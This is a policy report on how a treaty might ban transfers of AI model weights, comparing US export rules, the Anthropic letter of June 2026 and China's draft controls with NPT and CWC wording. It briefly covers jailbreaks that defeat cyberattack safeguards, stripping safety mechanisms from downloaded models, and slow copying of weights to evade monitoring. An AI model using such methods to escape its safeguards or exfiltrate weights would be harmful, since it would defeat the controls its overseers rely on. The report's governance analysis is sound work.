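# Restricting transfers of AI model weights by treaty: clauses, amendment delays, enforcement gaps and the comparison with chip controls

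## What are model weights, and what counts as transferring them?

Model weights are the numbers that an artificial intelligence model learns during training. Anyone who has the weights and a fairly small amount of code can run the model without the company that built it. Governments have therefore begun to ask whether export law should cover weights, as it already covers advanced chips. No treaty currently restricts the transfer of weights. The effect of such a treaty would depend partly on which acts it counts as transfers, and more acts could count than the word suggests.

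### Weights, code, data and chips

A large language model is a neural network, made of simple units that pass signals to one another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines weights as the parameters that represent the strength of the connections between those units. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights in response to examples, and nobody writes the resulting behaviour by hand. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty with commentary, describes an automated process that sets hundreds of billions to trillions of weights, which then determine what the model does.

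Training uses data, chips and training code to produce the weights. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, cited estimates of $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. Anyone who wants to reproduce a model's weights from scratch has to assemble all of these inputs again. According to RAND, someone who already has the file needs only computing power for inference and the model's architecture. Inference is the running of a trained model, and it cost less than half a cent per thousand word fragments at the time. The architecture is the layout of the network before training. It is a small piece of information that many engineers know, and a capable outsider might infer it from the structure of the weights.

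A holder can also change the model, usually by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists other things a holder can do: remove safety mechanisms, compress the model so that it costs less to run, build it into an agent with access to other software, and pass on the altered version. The holder can do all of this without the developer's cooperation or knowledge.

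Know-how is harder to isolate than weights. A developer can keep weights on a few secured servers, whereas its training techniques are spread across code, documents, conversations and the memories of its staff, as Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*. A rule about weights therefore covers a definite object, but better techniques let others catch up without the file. According to the same paper, such techniques halved the computing needed to reach a given level of performance roughly every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

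### How large the file is

A model with two trillion parameters, each stored in one byte, takes up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. At 10 gigabits per second, an ordinary speed for a data centre, the file would take about 27 minutes to transfer, or somewhat longer in practice because real connections rarely sustain their full rate. On a household line of 100 megabits per second, it would take just under two days.

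The file size of a model's weights depends as much on the storage format as on the number of parameters. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up roughly 1.4 terabytes at about half a byte each, according to Digital Trends' *China's Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download*. Transferring them at 10 gigabits per second would take about 19 minutes.

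RAND argues that the size of these files makes unauthorised copying easier to monitor or prevent, since a sudden outflow of terabytes ought to stand out. But a thief can copy them slowly. At one megabit per second, less than a video call often uses, the two-terabyte file would take about six months to copy.

### Forms of transfer

A weight transfer is any act that gives another state, company or person control of a usable copy of the weights. US export law already has terms for such acts, although most of them predate concerns about AI.

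The simplest case is sending the file abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs US export controls on commercial and dual-use goods, defines an export in *§ 734.13 Export* as a shipment or transmission out of the country "in any manner", which includes uploading the file or carrying it abroad on a drive. Under BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, storing unclassified data on a foreign server does not count as an export if the data stays end-to-end encrypted to a set standard, nobody outside the exchange gets the means to decrypt it, and the sender does not deliberately store it in a country on a restricted list. Knowingly handing over the password then needs the same permission as handing over the data, so the decisive step in transferring two terabytes of weights may be emailing a password.

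Developers also place copies on servers that a foreign company owns, often to serve nearby customers faster. The developer may keep every legal right to the copy, but a server ordinarily has to decrypt the weights to run them, and whoever controls the machines is well placed to take them. A data centre in one country may also belong to a company from another. A US rule of January 2025, now defunct, took both location and ownership into account, as the text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) shows.

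A transfer need not cross a border. Under the "deemed export" rule, which SLAC's *Deemed Export* explains for staff at that US laboratory, showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. This could affect daily work at an AI developer with international staff, depending largely on what kind of access each employee has. An engineer who can only query a model through a restricted interface holds no copy, and RAND notes that most uses of weights do not require free read access to the whole file. The BIS definition covers technology and source code but leaves out object code, the compiled form of a program that machines execute. A file of learned numbers does not obviously resemble any of these, so a treaty would do better to name weights explicitly.

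A foreign buyer can gain control of model weights by acquiring the company that holds them, even if the file stays on the same servers under the same staff. The BIS definition of an export covers a change of ownership or control only when the item is a spacecraft, so a treaty that borrowed the definition unchanged would miss these acquisitions. Governments usually handle them through separate laws on foreign investment.

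Publishing a model's weights makes them available to everyone at once. Models whose weights anyone can download, such as Kimi K3, are called open-weight. People often call them "open source", but *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) reserves that term for releases that go further, since most developers of open-weight models withhold their training data and training process. Under US export law, most unclassified technology and software is exempt from controls once someone has posted it on a public website without restrictions on further distribution (eCFR, *§ 734.7 Published*). This makes sense because a licence cannot protect what anyone may read. In a treaty, however, the same exemption would let a party that may not send a model to one foreign laboratory publish it online for all of them. Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with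 trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) put cumulative downloads of Chinese open-weight language models above 10 billion, but that total includes models of every size, so it gives little idea of how far the most capable ones have spread.

Unlike all of these, theft happens without the holder's consent. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights, though RAND had already counted at least one leak of a leading model. A ban on transferring weights binds the sender, and the victim of a theft has sent nothing, so a treaty would need a separate duty to keep weights secure in order to cover theft.

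### Hosted access and distillation

Most people who use AI never handle the model's weights. They have hosted access, which means they type a request into a website or app, or their software sends one through a programming interface, and the provider's servers run the model and return the answer. Some providers also let customers fine-tune a model this way while the weights stay on the provider's servers.

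A provider that hosts a model keeps control of it. The provider can watch for abuse, limit how much a customer uses, improve the safeguards, cut someone off or withdraw the model altogether. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* observes that it loses all of these powers over any copy that someone has downloaded. A foreign army might get equally good answers from a hosted model, but it would have to show its questions to the provider and trust the service to continue. National rules have tended to accept this distinction between hosted access and transferred weights. For instance, China's draft export controls of October 2026 do not cover websites, apps or programming interfaces, according to *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026).

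Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer sends the stronger model many questions, then trains its own model on the question-answer pairs. The new model has different weights, and perhaps a different size and architecture, but gains some of the stronger model's abilities. White House officials have accused Moonshot of distilling a model made by the US company Anthropic, according to Digital Trends. Even if a distilled model came very close to the original, no weight transfer would have taken place, because the original file never left its owner. To prevent distillation, a treaty would have to regulate hosted access or the use of outputs, which is a much wider undertaking.

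### Copying and recall

Unlike someone who ships a chip, someone who sends model weights still has them, and the recipient can make another copy in minutes. This undercuts counting objects, a method older arms control relies on heavily. An inspector who finds fewer missiles than a state declared knows that some have gone elsewhere. But finding a weight file where it should be doesn't show how many other copies exist, and neither does watching a copy being destroyed.

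Tse and colleagues note that a developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but cannot withdraw them afterwards. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can take a file down, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier to casual misuse. This does little to stop a determined user, because anyone who saved the file can post it elsewhere. The provider of a hosted model can correct a flaw for all its users at once, while the developer of an open-weight model can only offer a new version and hope that people adopt it. In The Wire China in June 2026, Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper describe the channels through which open-weight models cross borders as decentralised and often impossible to monitor.

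Hardware is the main limit on who can use a model once its weights are published. Kimi K3 is far too large for an ordinary computer and needs a server with several specialised chips. Tse and colleagues infer that the danger from the largest open-weight models lies mainly with well-resourced actors. This is some reassurance about lone criminals but less in arms control, where the recipients of concern include governments and large companies that already own such machines. A ban that takes effect a day after a model's publication has practically no effect on their access to that model and can only restrict its successors.

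### Treaties and export controls

The date on which a rule becomes binding matters a good deal, and treaties reach that date slowly. Negotiators first adopt a text, which fixes the wording but does not yet bind anyone to the treaty's obligations. States then sign it, get whatever approval their own law requires, and consent to be bound by ratifying it. In the United States, that approval normally takes two thirds of the senators present. The treaty enters into force, legally binding its parties, once it meets a condition in its own text, often a set number of ratifications. An amendment usually goes through much the same steps and binds only the states that ratify it. To avoid this, drafters often move details into a technical annex, an attached list or set of numbers that the parties may be able to change by a simpler procedure. One such procedure is tacit acceptance, under which a change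 binds every party that does not object by a deadline.

An export control is a national rule that requires a licence before listed goods, software or technology go to foreign recipients. One government can issue or drop such a rule alone, and can issue it quickly. The US rule of January 2025 took effect on the 13th of that month, while public comment stayed open until May, according to WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025). No other state has to adopt a similar rule. A treaty does create obligations between states, but it generally reaches companies only through each party's domestic law, so a treaty ban on weight transfers would probably still rely on export controls to operate day to day. The treaty's drafters can choose how many governments must agree to a change. Scher and colleagues want as many countries as possible to join their proposed agreement, but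 would let a small number modify it, starting with a council of two, the United States and China.

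## How have the United States and China restricted weight exports?

There is no treaty to study, so the practical experience comes from national law. Nearly all of the leading developers are in the United States and China. Since the start of 2025, the US government has issued a regulation and sent a letter to a single company, and China has produced a draft list. The regulation was never put into practice and the Chinese list is still a draft, so only the letter has visibly cut foreigners off from a model. Even so, the texts contain many of the decisions that treaty drafters would have to make, including whether use of a hosted model counts as a transfer.

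### The AI Diffusion Rule

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, commonly called the AI Diffusion Rule, on 15 January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. Most of it concerns chips, but it also added model weights to the Commerce Control List, the US list of goods, software and technology whose export may need a licence. The new entry is Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 4E091.

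ECCN 4E091 covers a model's weights if training the model took at least 10^26 operations. Fine-tuning counts towards the total, but collecting and sorting the training data does not. BIS used training computation as a stand-in for capability because, for a given architecture, models trained with more computation tend to perform better. It said it would consider other measures as they became available.

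BIS set the threshold at 10^26 training operations because controlling smaller models would have achieved little. Their weights were already stored on servers around the world, and foreign developers also offered models of that size. Government experts expected the next generation of models, above the threshold, to make it much easier to do things that threaten US security.

Above the line, sending weights to any country would have required a licence. BIS would normally have approved licences for 18 allies and partners, such as Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and refused them for other countries. Most transfers to those 18 would not have needed an application, because of License Exception AIA. The exception would also have let companies with headquarters in the United States or one of the 18 keep weights elsewhere, except in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.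 A US cloud company could therefore have kept weights in its own data centre in Brazil without a licence, but a Brazilian company would have needed one even for a data centre in London.

Anyone using the exemption had to ensure that the recipient had specific security measures in place. BIS gave companies until 15 January 2026 to comply with these security requirements, eight months longer than for the rest of the rule. Companies based in the United States or one of the 18 did not need a licence to let their foreign employees work with the weights, although the deemed-export rule would otherwise have required one.

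The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also claimed authority over weights that foreign companies trained abroad, if they used chips or servers covered by US export law. The claim was broad, because BIS had found that many foreign developers used chips made with US technology. BIS would probably have struggled to enforce it against a Chinese developer that didn't want a US licence. US cloud providers were easier to target. BIS warned them about helping companies based outside the favoured countries to train models above the threshold. If the weights then went to a restricted destination without a licence, the provider might have aided and abetted a violation.

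None of this applied to published weights, so a developer could release even a very large model without asking permission. BIS knew of no open-weight model above 10^26 operations at the time, and it judged that for now the benefits of publication outweighed the risks. It cited small research groups that study safety and small firms that had built leading translation software on open models. Further training did not bring a published model under control if it used no more than 2 × 10^25 operations or a quarter of the operations needed to match the best open model, whichever was higher.

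The main threshold also depended on the best open model. Suppose that someone published a model whose abilities took 3 × 10^26 operations to match. Closed models trained with fewer operations than that would no longer be controlled, because nobody would have a reason to divert them when an equal or better one was free. Any publisher, including a Chinese one, could raise the threshold this way. However, the control entry compares numbers of training operations, while BIS's explanation compares how powerful the models are. Read literally, the entry would hardly raise the threshold in response to an open model that reached top performance with unusually little computing.

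The rule added no restrictions on hosted access. BIS wanted foreigners to keep using the best US models through apps and APIs while the weights stayed in secure places, a strategy it described as focused on the weights' physical location.

### A rescission that left the text in place

Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply. On 13 May, the Commerce Department under President Trump announced in a press release that it was rescinding the rule. According to the compliance research company Kharon, the department complained, among other things, that the rule harmed relations with dozens of countries by downgrading them to second-tier status. The department promised to publish a formal rescission and told officials not to enforce the rule in the meantime, so ECCN 4E091 never stopped an export.

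A year later the formal rescission had still not appeared. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the press release was itself a rule. GAO reasoned that the instruction not to enforce applied to everyone, had future effect and carried out a policy, so the department should have submitted it to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) took this to mean that the AI Diffusion Rule remained legally in effect.

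GAO cannot force the Commerce Department to enforce a regulation, so its decision changed little in practice. But because the text survives, Commerce could revive the control on weights without drafting anything, consulting anyone or giving notice, as the National Law Review, a legal news site, pointed out in July 2026.

In the meantime, Commerce had included a smaller restriction on weights in a chip rule. In January 2026 it created a way to sell Nvidia's H200-class chips to China, subject to nine certifications. In one of them, according to the same account, cloud companies that receive the chips commit not to transfer weights trained on them.

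### The letter of 12 June 2026

On the evening of 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used a much quicker tool, sending Anthropic an "is-informed" letter. The department uses these letters to tell a single company directly that it needs a licence for a particular export, and they can stay private. When it sent one to Nvidia in April 2025 about sales of its H20 chip to China, the only public record was Nvidia's own notice to investors.

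The letter to Anthropic concerned Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which the company had released only days earlier. It required a licence to export the models or transfer them within a foreign country, according to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) by the law firm Mayer Brown. The requirement covered foreign persons anywhere, including Anthropic's own employees. Mayer Brown called it unprecedented to extend export controls to AI models and to the provision of access to them. ECCN 4E091 had already covered models for seventeen months, but nobody had applied it.

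Commerce was worried about a possible jailbreak, a trick that gets a model to ignore its safeguards, in this case those against helping with cyberattacks (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026, *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*). This probably explains why the letter treated hosted access as an export. Someone who can trick a hosted model into writing an attack does not need its weights, so a rule that only restricted transferring the weights would not have addressed the worry.

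Anthropic could not easily separate US users from foreign ones at its scale. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because a French student in Texas also counts as a foreign person. The company therefore disabled both models for all its customers, as S&P Global reported.

The letter also caused trouble inside the company. Graylin and Rosenwasser say that up to 70 percent of technical staff at leading US laboratories are foreign-born, and argue that a ban on foreign nationals denies most of these laboratories' engineers access to their own models. They probably overstate the effect, because many foreign-born engineers are US citizens or permanent residents, whom export law does not treat as foreign persons. Still, the letter at first lacked the Diffusion Rule's exemption for foreign employees.

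Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic again on 26 June. He had decided the safeguards were now good enough for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. According to Tech Policy Press, he dropped the licence requirement for named organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Fable 5 became available again on 1 July with additional safeguards, 19 days after the first letter. The National Law Review reported later that month that Mythos 5 was still limited to approved US institutions.

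Accounts differ on whether the order was fully withdrawn. A Shenzhen government trade bulletin, 深圳市商务发展促进中心's *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026), listed it as withdrawn on 6 July, while S&P Global described a partial reversal. S&P Global's description fits better with the continuing limits on Mythos 5. Neither letter appeared in the Federal Register, where the US government publishes its regulations, so outsiders rely largely on passages quoted by lawyers and journalists.

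### The dispute over access

The department's legal theory is open to challenge. The first letter reportedly relied on the Export Control Reform Act, the 2018 statute behind most US export rules, and on regulations about exports for foreign military-intelligence use. The statute also allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security, according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog. But even if Fable and Mythos are controlled technologies, the theory also requires an export. The letter covered sending or taking the models out of the country and releasing them to foreign citizens. The essay argues that neither the statute nor the regulations establish that access to a model is an export.

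The deemed-export rule supports this reading, since someone who types questions into Fable sees neither the weights nor the code. BIS's earlier Diffusion Rule also supports it, because it treated hosted access as the acceptable alternative to exporting weights. A bill in Congress, HR 2683, would add remote access to the activities that the Export Control Reform Act regulates, according to ModernAction's *US Lifts Export Controls on Anthropic AI Models*. The bill would be less necessary if the act already covered remote access, although legislators sometimes codify a power that an agency already claims.

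The department could reply that a model's answers also carry technology. For example, a hosted model could give a foreign user working code for an attack on a bank, wherever the weights are stored. This argument has some merit, but the controlled item would then be that particular answer, which falls well short of justifying a licence requirement for every question a foreigner asks.

The essay also suggests that Anthropic might have used the exemption for published software, but this argument seems weaker. Anthropic offered Fable to the public as a service but kept the weights to itself, and a service whose owner can turn customers away is rather different from a file that anyone may copy. Tech Policy Press noted that the letter of 26 June made these questions much less urgent but did not answer them.

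### Where US policy stands

The United States does not enforce its regulation on weights, but it has shown that it will use its power to issue letters. Officials have also dealt with companies individually. OpenAI reportedly agreed to let the government approve certain customers, according to the National Law Review, and Graylin and Rosenwasser say that the administration extended its restrictions to OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

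BIS has promised a replacement for the Diffusion Rule since May 2025. It sent a draft for White House review in February 2026 and withdrew it in March. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary responsible for BIS, told a House committee that regulatory action on AI and semiconductors "is coming". The department's regulatory plan committed it to issuing the replacement by 30 September and formally rescinding the old rule at the same time. Like its predecessor, the new rule would take effect before the public could comment. Writing before that deadline, the National Law Review speculated that the rule might cover models, access to them and perhaps their outputs.

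### China's Announcement 48

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries published Announcement No. 48, which proposed 40 additions to the country's Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export. Companies may not export prohibited technologies and need a licence to export restricted ones. The ministries have revised the catalogue several times since 2001. According to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), they added algorithms in 2020, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless it sold its US assets to an American company.

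Twenty-three of the 40 additions concern AI. The ministries would prohibit six and restrict 17, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal. The AI additions include software that writes malicious code, chip designs, and methods for linking more than 10,000 AI chips.

Weights fall under an entry for the core technologies of large models, which companies could export with a licence. The entry also covers source code, architecture, key checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training), and techniques for training models or running them faster. It is much wider than ECCN 4E091, which covered only the weights. A Chinese company that kept its weights in China but sold its training methods abroad could still need a licence.

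This entry covers a model if its training took at least 10^26 floating-point operations, if it has at least two trillion parameters, or if it ranks in the global top ten in certain capabilities at the time of export. The law firm Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) sets out these tests in English.

The computing test uses the same threshold as the US rule, but it would have covered no models when the draft came out. The newsletter ChinaTalk (2026), citing estimates by the research group Epoch AI, reported that the most heavily trained Chinese models had used about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold. The parameter test would have covered four models: Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8. Many Chinese developers, short of chips, build models that use only a small part of the network for each request, and such models can have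 a great many parameters without much training computation. ChinaTalk also notes that a developer could avoid the parameter test by keeping a model just under two trillion parameters.

The top-ten test leaves the most room for discretion. The draft lists overall performance, specialised abilities, worldwide usage, safety and training efficiency as criteria, adds "or others", and does not name anyone to do the ranking. A fairly weak model could qualify because many people use it.

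Other entries depend on a model's training data. Chinese law has a category of "important data", which the internet regulator defines broadly as information whose leak may endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety. A model trained on such data and then offered as a service would need an export licence. A model trained on "core data", a more sensitive category, could not be exported at all. Both law firms describe the important-data test as separate from the size tests, so a large enough model would need a licence whatever its training data. The Straits Times treated them as a single requirement.

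Jincheng Tongda & Neal describe two exceptions for important data. One applies if the data was lawfully available to the public. The other applies if important data made up no more than 0.1 percent of the data the developer used, and the developer shows that it did not substantially improve core research capabilities in the field concerned, that the necessary security measures were taken and that the model does not reproduce the data in its answers. Exporting the weights is enough for these entries to apply, even if the original data stays in China. A treaty partner would struggle to check a test like this, since a file of weights does not include a list of the data used to make it.

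### Services, foreign servers and open models

The Chinese commerce ministry bases its export controls on whether restricted technology moves from inside China to outside, so hosted access to a restricted model would not need an export licence. The ministry explained this in a set of questions and answers, which the technology news site IT之家 reprinted in *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026).

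The ministry also excluded lightweight versions that run on a customer's own device, such as a phone. This departs slightly from the ministry's reasoning, because the weights of a lightweight version do leave China. The ministry has not defined "lightweight" in detail, and Jincheng Tongda & Neal advise companies not to rely on the label alone.

Putting a restricted model on a server abroad would count as an export, even if the Chinese developer owns the server and never gives anyone else a copy. In that case the developer could get an automatic licence, which the ministry says would let it export almost as soon as it files. For example, a company that serves European customers from its own data centre in Frankfurt would need a licence to move the weights there, but not to answer the customers' questions. The company would normally need an ordinary licence to give a foreign customer the weights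 to run independently.

China's draft AI controls would not cover technology that has already entered the public domain through an open-source release or an academic paper, and Akin reads this exemption as applying to the prohibited entries too. Open-sourcing a restricted model that is not yet public appears to count as an export, for which the ministry again offers an automatic licence. If the licences really are automatic, developers may notice little difference from the US rule, which let them publish without one. But the Chinese government would learn of each major release in advance and could use the licensing procedure to delay it. ChinaTalk thinks the draft gives companies a reason to publish their largest models before the rules become final.

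The ministry also promised easier exports among members of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China has promoted, for purposes such as training and technology sharing, but it gave no details. The members could in time become a Chinese counterpart to the 18 countries that the US rule favoured.

### Registration from the first day

Since 16 October 2026, Announcement 48 has required companies to register with the commerce ministry before exporting any of the 40 technologies. This requirement took effect without waiting for the consultation, and it also covers exports already under way. Companies have to name the recipient and the destination, describe the technology and its use, and estimate the value, according to a Hong Kong news agency's summary, 經濟通's *擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026). No earlier revision of the catalogue came with such a requirement,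 and ChinaTalk sees it as a way for the government to collect information before it decides what to license. Jincheng Tongda & Neal stress that registering a technology does not mean it is already restricted.

Companies must register when they sell a technology to a foreign owner or license its use abroad, and the law firm gives licensing model weights as an example. They must also register when a foreign entity becomes the owner or actual controller of technology in China. This second requirement covers acquisitions, which the US definition of an export mostly does not cover.

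ChinaTalk connects the ownership rule to Manus, a Chinese AI-agent start-up that had moved to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy Manus in December 2025, but a Chinese security review led to the deal's reversal. Under the new rules, China could require an export licence for a similar purchase even if the company had moved its headquarters abroad.

It is less clear whether a developer has to register before publishing weights. Publication is not a sale, but an open licence lets foreigners use the technology. The registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open-source releases and to code shared within a corporate group. Akin wrote in November that it was still unsettled which activities require registration.

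The consultation closed on 15 November. Akin still described the list as a proposal on 20 November, and no final version appears to have followed by early December. The registration duty lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect. The ministry has said it will keep adjusting the catalogue and remove technologies that are no longer advanced.

### Where the lines fall

The two governments' written rules are closer to each other than either is to the letter that Commerce sent to Anthropic.

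| | US Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | US letter, June 2026 | Chinese draft, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Closed models, from 10^26 training operations | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Models that meet a computing, size, ranking or data test |
| Foreign use of a hosted model | No new restriction | Licence | No licence |
| Developer's own servers abroad | Exempt in most countries, with security measures | Licence | Automatic licence |
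| First publication of weights | No licence | Not an issue, as both models were closed | Automatic licence |
| Practical effect | None, as enforcement never began | Both models offline within a day or so, one for 19 days | Registration only, so far |

The Diffusion Rule and the Chinese draft both control the weights file but not its users. A developer can comply with such controls because it knows where it has put its weights. The letter restricted users by nationality, so Anthropic would have had to establish every user's nationality to block only the users it covered. A treaty that treated hosted access as a transfer would require every provider it covered to do the same.

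Both governments could impose restrictions quickly because they acted alone. Commerce's letter required licences from the evening it was sent, and China's registration duty began the day it was announced. Commerce could also reverse course quickly. It ended enforcement of ECCN 4E091 with a press release and undid much of its letter within three weeks. A treaty would make restrictions slower to impose and to lift, which would help a state that wants to rely on the other side's restrictions but hinder one that has just discovered a dangerous model.

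Acting alone also limits what a government can achieve. Each country's rules mainly bind its own developers, although BIS claims authority over foreign weights trained on US-controlled chips. The day after the letter to Anthropic, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 for anyone to download, and US government evaluators judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at the time.

The two written rules would have affected each other, although nobody designed them together. A strong enough open model from China could have exempted closed US models from the Diffusion Rule. Under the Chinese draft, a series of new US models could push a Chinese model out of the global top ten. If that model was also below the other thresholds, its developer could then export the weights without a licence.

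## What could a treaty ban on weight transfers say?

A treaty could ban weight transfers in a single sentence, as the United Nations' *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) does for lasers designed to blind people. Its parties "shall not transfer such weapons to any State or non-State entity". The same sentence about weights would not settle, for example, whether putting them on a server abroad, a company takeover or a public release counts as a transfer. Older arms control treaties have fuller wording that drafters could borrow. The draft treaties on AI contain little about weight transfers.

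### Wording from older treaties

Article I of the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and Article I of the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) both contain longer bans. The UN's disarmament office, UNODA, publishes the NPT text as *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, and the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site reproduces the CWC text as *CWC Treaty*.

| | NPT, Article I | CWC, Article I | Laser protocol, Article 1 |
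|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden recipients | "any recipient whatsoever" | "anyone" | "any State or non-State entity" |
| Indirect transfers | Included | Included | Not mentioned |
| Handing over control | Included | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Assistance | Forbidden if it helps a state without nuclear weapons to make or acquire them | Forbidden if it helps anyone do what the treaty prohibits | Not mentioned |
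| Weapons that parties already have | Five states keep theirs for now | Parties must destroy them | Parties may keep them |

All three bans cover companies and individuals as recipients. They are less clear about private senders, because the promises bind states. This matters little for nuclear warheads, which governments hold, but private companies hold most of the leading AI models. A treaty on weights would therefore have to make each party control its own companies. There is precedent for this. Scher and colleagues point out that the United States passed a law in 1998 to make American companies comply with the CWC.

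The laser protocol is the most relevant of the three for a state that wants to keep a technology but stop it from spreading, since it doesn't ban production. But its definition would be hard to reuse because it covers only lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. According to a summary by the Federation of American Scientists, the protocol allows for accidental blinding from lawful uses of other lasers, such as against optical equipment. A general-purpose AI model has no single intended use. Under a similar test, a model that could plan a cyberattack would fall outside the ban if its developer had designed it to write software. The protocol also has no provisions for verifying compliance.

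The NPT binds recipients as well as senders. Under Article II, which Hood (2026) examines in *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's Gordian Knot*, states without nuclear weapons promise not to receive them from anyone. The CWC has a similar effect because it bans acquisition. If a treaty on weights bound only senders, a party could accept a model from a country outside the treaty or buy a stolen copy.

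### Indirect transfers, assistance and control

Applied to weights, "directly or indirectly" would cover a developer that sends a model to a subsidiary in Singapore, knowing that the subsidiary will pass it on, or one that sends the file in pieces through several companies. Someone who has fine-tuned a published model can also send just the changes to its weights, which the recipient can add to the public copy to get the new model. The file of changes is useless by itself, so a ban on transferring "a model" might miss it.

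The phrase probably would not extend the ban to theft or distillation, so parties that want to include either should name it.

A ban on "assisting" would cover very different acts depending on which treaty's wording it followed. The NPT bans helping a state without nuclear weapons to make them. With that wording, a treaty on weights might forbid a company to rent computing time to a foreign developer, lend it engineers or publish a better training method. The CWC bans helping anyone do what the treaty itself prohibits. In a treaty that prohibited only transfers, this would cover acts such as brokering a sale or running the website that distributes the file. The CWC wording suits a transfer ban better because companies could tell fairly easily which acts it covers.

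The NPT's ban on assistance does not apply among the five recognised nuclear powers. Article I stops them from giving each other warheads, but not from helping each other build them. If an AI treaty copied this rule and gave the United States and China the same status, a US company could not send weights to a Chinese one but could help it train a model.

States have argued for decades about the NPT's ban on handing over "control" of nuclear weapons. The United States keeps nuclear weapons in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey. US forces hold them in peacetime, but NATO policy allows the host countries' forces to use them in a war, and those forces train to do so. NATO members argue that a transfer takes place only if the weapons are in another state and control over them has also passed. Many other parties consider the stationing and training to be transfers already.

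Hood concludes that the NPT's text, the negotiating records and 57 years of practice do not settle whether stationing, training and joint planning are legal. In Hood's view, they do establish that the NPT still applies in wartime, so handing over control then would be illegal. The United States has argued that the treaty does not apply in wartime. Colangelo (2025), in *The Legality of Nuclear-Weapons Sharing Arrangements Under International Law*, is more confident that certain sharing arrangements are legal. Russia has also found the ambiguity useful. President Putin justified stationing nuclear weapons in Belarus in 2023 by pointing out that the United States had done the same for decades.

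Weights on an ally's server raise the same problem, except that a warhead can be taken back, whereas an ally that gets into the server for an hour can keep a copy of the weights for good. A treaty should therefore say that the host has control if it could copy the weights or run them without the developer's consent, whoever owns the file. The treaty could also borrow the CWC's phrase "never under any circumstances", which would help prevent a dispute about whether the ban applies in wartime.

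### Five possible clauses

The strictest clause would forbid parties to transfer covered weights (those above an agreed capability threshold) to anyone. A party could still develop and run such models and sell hosted access worldwide. But it could not give a copy to an allied government, and without an exception a US developer might not be able to use its own data centre in Ireland. The clause would also make outside testing harder. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, describe evaluations in which testers examine a model's inner workings, sometimes including its weights. They note that national AI safety institutes may be able to run such tests only on models from their own jurisdiction, and a flat ban would make this limit permanent.

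A milder clause would ban transfers to countries outside the treaty and require a licence for transfers among its parties. Scher and colleagues wrote a similar clause for AI chips, under which the treaty's technical body would normally approve sales between parties and refuse sales to anyone else. This gives countries a reason to join. In a similar 2023 proposal by Trager and others, which Scholefield and colleagues summarise, an international organisation would certify that states meet its standards, and certified states would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states. If "AI products" included weights, this would amount to a ban on transfers to non-parties.

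Normally approving transfers between parties makes less sense for weights than for chips. The United States and China would both be parties, and neither is likely to want a presumption that its companies may send their best models to the other's. A country could also join, collect weights and leave. Scher and colleagues worry about this with chip-making equipment, which stays useful for many years, so they would allow transfers only if every member of the treaty's executive council agreed. They worry less about chips, which typically last only a few years. Weights do not wear out, although newer models overtake them. Their draft would require a departing state to give up its large chip clusters or make them inoperable, but no inspector could confirm that it had deleted every copy of a model. The stricter rule for equipment therefore seems better suited to weights.

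A third clause would ban only publication. It would let a developer sell weights privately to anyone, including a foreign army, unless national law stopped the sale. Existing national texts do almost the reverse, since the US rule exempted published weights and the Chinese draft offers an automatic licence for open-source releases. The clause would clearly be easier to enforce, because publication is a public act, but the parties would still have to define publication. If a developer gave the weights to 5,000 approved researchers in 60 countries, each of whom promised not to share them, it would be hard to say whether that was a publication or 5,000 private transfers.

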